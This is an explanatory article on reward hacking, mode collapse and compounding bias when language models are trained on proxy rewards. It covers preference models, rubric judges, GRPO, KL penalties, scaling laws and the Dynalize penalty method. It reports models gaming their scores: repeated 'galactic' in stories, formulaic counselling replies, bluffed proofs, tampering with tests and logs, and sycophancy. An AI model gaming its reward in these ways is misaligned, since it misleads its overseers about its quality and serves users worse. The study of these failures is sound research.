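# Reward hacking, mode collapse and compounding bias in self-improving models trained on proxy rewards for open-ended tasks

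## Training a model when there is no answer key

Reward hacking, mode collapse and compounding bias can occur when developers train a language model on a score that only approximates what they want. These failures arise in post-training, which comes after the model has learned to predict text in pretraining. Developers often use reinforcement learning at this stage. The model writes responses to prompts, an automatic process scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model's resulting behavior depends heavily on where the scores come from.

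### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

A maths problem is easy to score. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. Unit tests do the same for code. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such checks give clear results without human judgement but need a known answer or a formal specification. They can also miss faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

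A short story has no answer key, since two stories written for the same prompt can both be good and have almost nothing in common. Someone could, in principle, test a research plan by carrying it out. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls this the ideal evaluation but uses a language model to grade plans, because no training run can wait for thousands of studies to finish.

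A counselling reply is even harder to judge, because its effect depends on the person who reads it and experts disagree about what makes a good one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate model responses, even with a shared and calibrated marking scheme. They also argue that a written scheme covers only what its writers thought to include.

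Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Here it means a probability distribution over the responses the model might give to a prompt. Intended quality is what the trainer wants from a response. Nobody can measure it directly on open-ended tasks, so training uses a proxy reward, a number that stands in for it. The evaluator is whatever produces that number.

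### Three kinds of evaluator

**Preference models.** A preference model, also known as a reward model, learns from choices. People, or sometimes another language model, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a network to give any single response a score, r. The network is usually a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next word. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices:

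P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network until the choices people made are as probable as possible under the formula.

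The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves those choices unchanged, so a 7 for a sonnet and a 7 for a complaint letter need not mean the same thing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift does not change the best policy either. A more serious worry is that if the people who compared responses tended to prefer long or neatly formatted ones, the network can learn to score length and formatting.

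**Judges with rubrics.** A judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade responses. In the simplest arrangement it reads the prompt and the response and gives a mark from 1 to 10. A more detailed arrangement supplies a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. Suppose the prompt asks for a plan to study whether a later start to the school day improves exam results. An invented rubric, with two plans marked against it, might look like this:

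| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the pupils with others whose start time stays the same | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| States in advance which results would count as an improvement | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a timetable | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted score | | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The score is the sum of the verdicts, each multiplied by its weight, divided by the sum of the weights, which is 2.0 here. The three weights are the ones Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave to criteria labelled essential, important and optional in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They note that an answer key is a special case of this formula, in which the rubric has one criterion that a program can check.

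The two plans get the same score, even though Plan B has no comparison group and so cannot answer its research question. With a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation.

The way points are calculated also affects the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes criteria for undesirable behaviour and gives a response credit for each one it avoids, so even an empty response earns something. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead subtracts points when the behaviour occurs, so an empty response gets nothing for avoiding it. When the judge gives graded marks rather than a yes or no, criteria with equal weights can still affect the total unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that the gap between a judge's marks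 for meeting and for missing a criterion varies between criteria, so a criterion with a wide gap moves the total more.

Developers can avoid the fixed sum by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, scores were up to 31% higher in relative terms than after training on a judge's mark without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so the figure does not come from a held-out evaluator (one not used in training). On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, the relative gain was 7%. The two tests cover different subjects and used different training data, so the gap between the gains does not measure how much using the same judge inflated the HealthBench result.

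In **self-grading**, the model being trained evaluates its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompt the model to score its responses out of five. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version without written grading, in which the reward is the log probability the model assigns to its own response.

### One training step

A training algorithm turns the evaluator's scores into changes in the policy. A common choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model for mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected score. GRPO doesn't need that network because it compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt.

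Suppose the policy writes four plans for the school-day study and the judge scores them with the rubric above. The mean score is 0.50.

| Plan | Score | Score minus mean | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | +0.35 | Up |
| 2 | 0.65 | +0.15 | Up, by less |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.15 | Down |
| 4 | 0.15 | −0.35 | Down, by more |

The third column shows the advantage. The algorithm raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage, lowers the probability of the others, and caps how far one update can go. It then moves on to new prompts. Real groups have more than four responses. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Baldo and colleagues used 16.

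In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or part of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. If Plan 1 scored well because of its sound comparison group but also opens with a paragraph of padding, the update makes both more likely. Over many prompts, the effect on padding should cancel out if padding is no more common in high-scoring responses than in low-scoring ones, but it won't if the evaluator gives padded responses higher scores.

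The comparison is also purely relative. If four weak plans score 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35, the last has an advantage of +0.15, the same as the much better Plan 2. If all four score the same, their scores don't change the policy.

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Baldo and colleagues leave this step out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, as a side effect, prompts on which the scores vary little produce larger advantages. In the examples here, the best of the four weak plans would get an advantage of about 1.7, against 1.3 for Plan 1. That may be useful when a program has checked the answers, but with a noisy judge, a small and perhaps accidental difference in marks can cause a large update to the model.

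### The penalty for moving away

Training on the proxy reward alone would let the policy go wherever the scores are highest. Developers therefore usually add a charge for distance from a reference model, typically a copy of the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The training objective is then to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler. Researchers can estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the policy, dividing each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically.

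The coefficient β (beta) sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model even when moving would raise its reward, while a small β lets it change a great deal for a modest gain in score. Suppose training has made one response ten times as probable as it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so at β = 0.1 the penalty for that response is 0.23, which is substantial if rewards run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.023, which hardly matters. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used 0.0001 by default, though values from different projects are hard to compare because their reward scales differ.

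Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the preference model is accurate, and it preserves variety, so that the policy does not settle on single high-reward answers. But the penalty measures only distance, so it penalizes a shift towards better counselling as much as an equally large shift towards flattery.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without building a separate preference model. It trains the policy on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and measuring both against the reference model. The method still relies on an evaluator, because a person or a model has to choose the preferred response in each pair.

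### Repeating the process

As training changes the policy, its responses become less like the examples that the preference model learned from. Wolf and colleagues describe how the preference model then has to score a kind of text it has not seen before, which makes its scores less trustworthy. One remedy is to stop, gather fresh judgements on the new responses and train again.

In each round of this cycle, the current policy writes responses, the evaluator scores or ranks them, and training produces a new policy, which starts the next round. When people or models supply new comparisons, developers may also retrain the preference model before using it to train the policy. A self-improvement loop is a series of these rounds in which the model generates much of its own training data. Loops differ in what they carry from one round to the next.

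Developers can start each round of training from the latest policy, the original policy, or a blend of the two policies' weights. Starting from the latest policy saves work but carries forward any bad behavior learned in an earlier round, and Wolf and colleagues warn that later training may not remove it.

The evaluator can stay fixed throughout, which makes scores from different rounds comparable but leaves its errors in place. Developers can also retrain it each round, or average the scores of several generations of preference models. In self-grading, the evaluator changes whenever the policy does, because they are the same model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, a variant of self-grading that trains the model both to answer and to judge, rewarding it for the quality of its evaluations.

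Some loops also replace the reference model. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* sets it to the current policy at the start of each round, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a loop that does the same. The KL penalty then applies only to changes within a single round, so the policy can end up far from the original model even if the penalty is small in every round.

The data changes too, since each round brings new responses and may bring new prompts. In the main experiments of Yuan and colleagues, a separate fixed model wrote the new prompts. Training can also reuse older data. *DeepSeekMath* included 10% historical data when retraining its preference model, and Wolf and colleagues compared training on all past comparisons with training on the latest batch alone. A loop that discards older data depends more heavily on the most recent policy's responses.

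Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its proxy reward in ways that leave the intended quality unchanged or lower it. Mode collapse occurs when a policy's outputs concentrate on a few kinds of response, though many kinds would be good. Compounding bias is a systematic preference or habit that grows over successive training rounds because each round builds on the last.

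## Reward hacking: what counts, and why optimisation produces it

When a model's scores rise during training, the model may be writing better responses, exploiting a mistake in the evaluator, or both. To tell these apart, researchers compare the model's average proxy reward with its average intended quality. Theorists call this quality the true reward and treat it as a fixed function so that they can prove things about it.

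### Two formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition. It applies to a pair of reward functions and a set of policies. Write J_proxy(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J_true(π) for its average true reward. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

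J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ would raise the score and lower the quality. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because any choice of rooms that scores higher than another on this proxy is at least as good for the owner.

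The second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on six days in ten and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic on five days in ten and the kitchen every day. The proxy favours the first by 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner gets 0.6 points a day from the first and 1.5 from the second. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help.

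A language model samples its responses, so it is a randomised policy. The proof does not strictly cover neural networks, because their weights cannot produce every possible distribution, but Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It is symmetric, so it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well by the true reward, which training is unlikely to find. A reward can also be hackable without a particular training run going wrong.

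Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking by the result of training. They start from a base policy, which for a language model is usually the reference model. Their definition has two conditions:

- Over the base policy's behaviour, the proxy reward has a positive correlation with the true reward.
- The policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

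The first condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Training a model on the true reward multiplied by −1 would lower quality, for example, but would not count as reward hacking. The second condition sets a threshold so that mediocre results do not count. In one test, a few automated cars help to regulate traffic and are rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. With human-like driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. After optimisation, the automated cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic flows freely, and drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

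Laidlaw and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model, with a small preference model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for the true reward. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training on the proxy without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, which meets their definition of reward hacking. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and calls it less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. This definition is more useful for judging a finished model, but it does not cover a policy that improves greatly and then loses most of the gain, if the policy still ends above its starting point.

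### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose training adds useful facts to a model's answers, which raises quality by 0.6, and also adds padding, which lowers it by 0.2. Average quality rises by 0.4, so under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition no hacking has occurred. But if the evaluator rewarded the padding, the model raised part of its score in a way that made its answers worse, which is reward hacking in the ordinary sense. The formal definition is based on the net change in quality, which matters when deciding whether to use the model, but a developer also needs to know about the padding to correct the evaluator.

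Opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless once, but it becomes a fault when most replies do it. If the true reward depends on each reply separately, neither formal definition captures this fault, because both compute a policy's true reward as an average over individual responses. A word that doesn't lower the reward for any single reply doesn't lower the average, however common it becomes. An evaluator that reads one reply at a time also can't detect the repetition. To count it as a fault, the trainer has to define intended quality over a collection of replies.

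Readers may also like something that the trainer did not intend, such as flattery. Flattery that wins higher scores is a hack if the trainer wants sound advice, but a success if the trainer only wants satisfied readers. The definitions take the true reward as given, so they cannot settle which of these the trainer should want. They do show why the choice of test matters, since a test based on readers' preferences will record the flattery as an improvement even when it is a hack.

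None of these definitions requires the model to understand that it is exploiting a mistake, so reward hacking is broader than deliberate cheating. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to infer understanding from results. It tests language models in small text-based games, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one game, the hidden score measures whether the agent accepts being shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got roughly the maximum hidden score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

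A model can also get a poor hidden score because it misunderstood the task. In a boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged −9 on the hidden score when its prompt did not mention the goal, and 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps. The maximum is about 45, so not knowing the goal explains much of the shortfall but not all of it.

### Goodhart's law in numbers

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This can happen without any cheating, as a simple calculation shows.

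Suppose a response's score equals its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A developer draws 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n sampling. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal values is 2.51 on average, so the expected top score is 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Because quality and error have the same variance, each makes up half of any given score on average, and the expected quality of the chosen response is only about 1.77.

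| Responses drawn | Expected top score | Expected quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The score overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but the improvement is real and continues as the number of responses grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this overstatement to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Random error produces a gap between the training score and a held-out evaluation whenever someone selects on the score, so such a gap is weak evidence of reward hacking.

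The size of the error changes how quickly quality rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that with normal, independent quality and error, the expected share of quality in an above-average score is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error had a standard deviation of 2, this share would be one fifth, and the best of 100 responses would have an expected quality of about 1.12. The gain is smaller, but more selection still raises expected quality. Quality can stall or fall only if the model includes something else.

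### What makes quality stall or fall

One possibility is a heavy-tailed error, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. A response could score 20 by having a quality of 10 and an error of 10, or a quality of 0 and an error of 20. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the even split is far more likely, because an error of 20 is so rare. If the probability density of the error instead falls with the cube of its size, an error of 20 is only eight times rarer than an error of 10, while a quality of 10 is still about 5 × 10²¹ times rarer than a quality of 0. Almost every response that scores 20 is then an ordinary one that the evaluator has badly misjudged. As the developer draws more responses, the expected quality of the highest-scoring one eventually falls back towards the average.

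A single rare mistake can have a similar effect over a limited range. Suppose the score equals quality, except that one response in 100 contains a phrase for which the evaluator wrongly adds ten points. The best of 10 responses has an expected quality of 1.39, and the best of 30 has 1.53. For the best of 100, expected quality drops to 1.09, because the pool has a 63% chance of containing the phrase, and the evaluator almost always picks a response with the phrase if there is one. At 1,000 responses, expected quality recovers to about 1.5, because around ten responses contain the phrase and the evaluator picks the best of them.

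In both examples the error is independent of quality, which limits the damage. A better response is always at least as likely to win as a worse one, so the winner's expected quality cannot drop below that of an average response. Selection can produce a worse outcome than no selection only if the error depends on the kind of response.

Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the evaluator's training data, so it learned to always score longer answers higher. For an answer with x hundred extra words, let the score be x and the quality be x − x²/4. If the training data contains only answers with up to 100 extra words, score and quality differ by at most 0.25 in that range. Beyond it, quality peaks at 200 extra words, returns to its starting value at 400, and falls to −3 at 600, where the score is 6. The error grows as the policy moves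 further from the training data, and optimisation moves it that way because longer answers score higher.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that captures this. Measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, and let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which also measures how far the new policy has moved. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts one, so χ² grows much faster when the new policy produces text that was very unlikely under the base policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least 1. If further training raises the proxy gain to 2.3 and χ² to 16, the bound falls to about −0.1 and no longer rules out a loss.

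The bound suggests penalising χ² instead of KL. In the language-model test described above, the χ² penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for KL. That difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the experiment gives only weak support for changing the penalty.

### How quality changes with distance

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the quality of a language model's responses rises and then falls under optimisation. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller proxy preference models on its labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the gold score.

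They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives the divergence directly, so the best of 100 has a KL of 3.6 and a d of 1.9. Two curves fitted the results, each with constants α and β that depend on the proxy:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the curves gives the height of each peak.

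| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is back to zero | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at e (about 2.7) times its peak distance. The two methods have different values of α and β, so the table doesn't show which peaks higher. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails for very small changes.

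Researchers disagree about where on these curves hacking begins. Khalaf and colleagues place the threshold at the peak, after which further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues place it where the gain in true reward returns to zero, because beyond that point the policy is worse than the one it started from.

In the earlier example with normal errors, expected quality divided by d is 0.92 for the best of 10, 0.93 for the best of 100 and 0.94 for the best of 1,000. This ratio is almost constant, so β would be close to zero. A clearly positive β indicates a kind of error that the simple model lacks. Gao and colleagues think that most of the decline comes from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, but they did not run an experiment to separate this cause from heavy-tailed error.

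Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quality peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. The result is compatible with the benefit that Laidlaw and colleagues found from a penalty, because they mainly compared training with and without one, and that comparison did not include a policy stopped at its best point.

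A more basic limitation is that the gold standard was a preference model, so the experiment measures only the loss from learning that model's preferences imperfectly. If people reward flattery that the trainer does not want, a gold model trained on their choices will reward it too, and its scores can keep rising while the quality the trainer intended falls.

### Other methods, and selection at inference time

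*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in DPO too, even though DPO has no separate preference model to exploit. The study used GPT-4's choices between responses to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, had a similar error. The data therefore supports a rise and then a fall in quality more strongly than it supports either formula. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

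Overoptimisation can occur without training, when a developer leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses best-of-n sampling at inference time. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem for this case: as n increases, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start.

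The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold that generally. In the example of the phrase worth ten undeserved points, expected quality rises until n is around 25, then falls, then rises again, and this pattern remains if quality is bounded by capping it at five points above or below average. For best-of-n, expected quality does turn only once if quality rises and then falls as the score increases, as in the length example. Whether there is one peak therefore depends on the evaluator's errors.

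Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a method for finding the best n. It locates the turning point using a set of responses that have both proxy and true scores. On open-ended tasks, the true scores have to come from human ratings or a held-out evaluator.

How far a developer can safely optimise also depends on how much preference data the evaluator learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in quality that grows roughly as

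√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The reasoning resembles the best-of-100 example. If qualities follow a normal distribution, a policy that moves a distance K can gain at most about √(2K) standard deviations. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of those is only about √(2 ln(2M)) standard deviations above average. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, moving further adds risk without any new information about which responses are good.

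Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter preference model as the gold standard and trained proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that selection could reach. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation with noise-free labels and ln M explained 99.0%, while ln M did slightly better with noisy labels. The advantage of √ln M was clearer for the larger proxies. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the main finding that extra data brings slowly diminishing gains. Multiplying the data by 500 increases √ln M by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses, so it is unclear whether the same limit applies to a policy that changes through training.

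### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which attributes reward hacking to three interacting forces. First, an evaluator compresses many aspects of a response, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into a simple score. Second, optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the evaluator scores wrongly. Third, the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other during training, which can preserve their shared blind spots.

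A proxy reward compresses each response into a single score, so different responses can receive the same one. A weak judge may score a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. Equal scores alone don't push training towards fabrication, but training will favour fabrication if it earns high scores more often. Suppose the judge gives 1 to anything that looks complete and 0 otherwise. If the policy produces a complete argument in two out of ten honest attempts, while its bluffs look complete nine times out of ten, honest attempts earn 0.2 on average and bluffs earn 0.9. Training will therefore make bluffing more common.

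Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure when it is optimised, but doesn't specify what the measure has lost. The hypothesis concerns that loss, and Wang and colleagues use it to sort hacks by what they exploit. Some hacks use surface features such as length and politeness. Others fabricate reasoning that the evaluator cannot distinguish from real reasoning, exploit the biases of a particular judge, or alter the tests and logs that produce the score. The examples above don't cover the third force, mutual adaptation, because the evaluator in them never changes.

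Compression is too broad an explanation. Wang and colleagues also write the true reward as a single number, so it too compresses many aspects of a response. The robot's proxy that ignored the kitchen lost information but was still safe as long as the robot made definite choices. Conversely, an evaluator could take every relevant aspect into account and still give length too much weight. Reward hacking depends on whether the score reverses the order of better and worse responses that the policy can reach, which is close to the definition that Skalse and colleagues had already given. The hypothesis also has no measure of how much a score compresses, so unlike Gao and colleagues' fitted curves, it cannot predict where quality will peak.

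## How writing and counselling models exploit learned preference scores

A preference model learns from people's choices but not their reasons, so a policy can raise its score by repeating any feature that often accompanied the preferred text. Baldo and colleagues observed this in short-story writing and counselling replies.

### Training on the preference score alone

Both experiments used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a post-trained language model. Each run lasted 200 steps, and at each step the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 prompts.

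The story prompts and their preference model came from LitBench, a public collection of human choices between stories. The counselling prompts came from 10,000 private conversations, and a proprietary preference model trained on clinical psychologists' judgements scored the replies. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the counselling half of the study.

Baldo and colleagues estimated intended quality by testing the policy during training on two benchmarks that were not used in the reward. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a judge marks 96 stories on 22 criteria to produce a score out of 100. In MindEval, the policy counsels a simulated patient over ten turns, and a judge marks the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

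The preference scores kept rising in both runs, but the benchmark scores fell from their peaks, from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories and from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling by the end of the runs.

By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. In counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Replies also became longer and more formulaic. One client mentioned meeting their wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream with her. The policy wrongly treated this ordinary afternoon as the couple's first meeting. It praised the lovely image, repeated it back, asked what the wife was like "on that first date", and then offered two other topics.

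About half of the fall in the MindEval score came from one criterion, natural and unrepetitive wording. The mark for this criterion dropped from 3.29 to 2.52 between the best checkpoint and the last quarter of training, while the mark for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

Habits also spread into the policy's written reasoning, although the preference model scored only the final text. In the story run, the share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that habits carry over because the policy writes its answer with the reasoning in context. The training algorithm may also contribute if it gives the reasoning the same advantage as the answer.

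To test whether longer conversations would expose the repetition, Baldo and colleagues let the counselling policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so that the preference model could see the earlier ones. The MindEval score still rose and then fell, while the preference score kept climbing.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues propose a remedy called Dynalize, which keeps the preference model but deducts points for faults that it appears to reward:

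1. Every five steps, Dynalize samples 32 recent responses and passes them to a large language model, the proposer, along with their preference scores and the current list of penalties.
2. The proposer looks for faults that high-scoring responses share. It can add at most one penalty each time, and it must find the fault in responses to at least two prompts.
3. A further check discards the new penalty if an existing one already covers the fault.
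4. A smaller language model, the judge, checks every new response against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses shows the fault.

The reward is then

preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose one reply has a preference score of 1.4 and triggers two penalties, while a plainer reply scores 0.9 and triggers none. The rewards are 0.4 and 0.9, so training now favours the plainer reply.

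The proposer can detect repetition because it processes many responses together. But the judge evaluates one reply at a time, so Dynalize can't allow a habit in moderation and instead deducts points for every occurrence. At step 47, Dynalize added a penalty for opening with filler such as "Okay, so".

Over 200 steps, the proposer wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. One story penalty covers stakes that grow out of proportion, such as a sheep that holds a continent together. Another covers villains who abandon their whole outlook after a short speech.

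| Benchmark | Preference model alone, best checkpoint | Preference model alone, steps 150–200 | With Dynalize, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Counselling (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have closed 60% of Dynalize's late lead for stories and two-thirds of it for counselling. But finding that checkpoint requires a reliable benchmark, and Dynalize also reached higher peaks, at 62.1 for stories and 3.92 for counselling. Its scores also fell after those peaks, to 60.5 and 3.80 at the final step.

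One language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patient and judged both benchmarks. Two other models judged the same counselling conversations and put Dynalize ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2, so bias in that one judge is unlikely to explain the counselling result. No other model judged the stories, and no psychologists or readers compared the finished policies.

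The penalties also depend on the proposer's taste. Several target restating what the client said or phrasing a question tentatively, though a psychologist might have good reason to prefer either. The check for duplicates seems weak too. Five of the counselling penalties describe slightly different ways of over-explaining why a technique works, so a reply could lose 2.5 points for one fault if all five were on the list together.

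Dynalize adds a judge's check to each of the 512 responses in a training step. The proposer finds faults by reading the policy's responses, so it can act on a habit only after the habit has appeared.

### What preference models get wrong

The "galactic" example shows a flaw in the LitBench preference model, but not how common such flaws are. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public preference models for specific biases. Four were recent models near the top of a standard ranking, and the fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

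They also tried a simple repair. Before a preference model gives its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, or vector, h. Fein and colleagues averaged the vectors of wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct answers, and scaled the difference to length one. The result is a direction, p, that roughly represents wordiness. They then removed that component from every vector:

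h′ = h − (p · h)p

The model's final layer scores h′ instead of h. This needs no retraining, but it can work well only if the bias lies mostly along one direction that carries little useful information.

| Bias | What Fein and colleagues found | Result of the linear correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones marked them down | Smaller bias in both directions |
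| Overconfidence | All five scored a wrong answer higher when it expressed no doubt | Smaller bias in all five |
| Position | The place of the right answer among the options affected its score | Less variation in three models |
| Sycophancy | With a wrong suggestion from the user, the models backed it in 24% to 63% of cases | Wrong agreement fell only at the expense of right agreement or with other losses |
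| Model-specific style | Scores varied with how closely a text resembled the output of particular language models | Resistant, in their classification |

The length result shows that correcting one bias can create another. The developers of the newer models curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, but several of the models then scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one too often. To test for a bias towards overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, and the models' accuracy at choosing them fell by an average of 22.6%.

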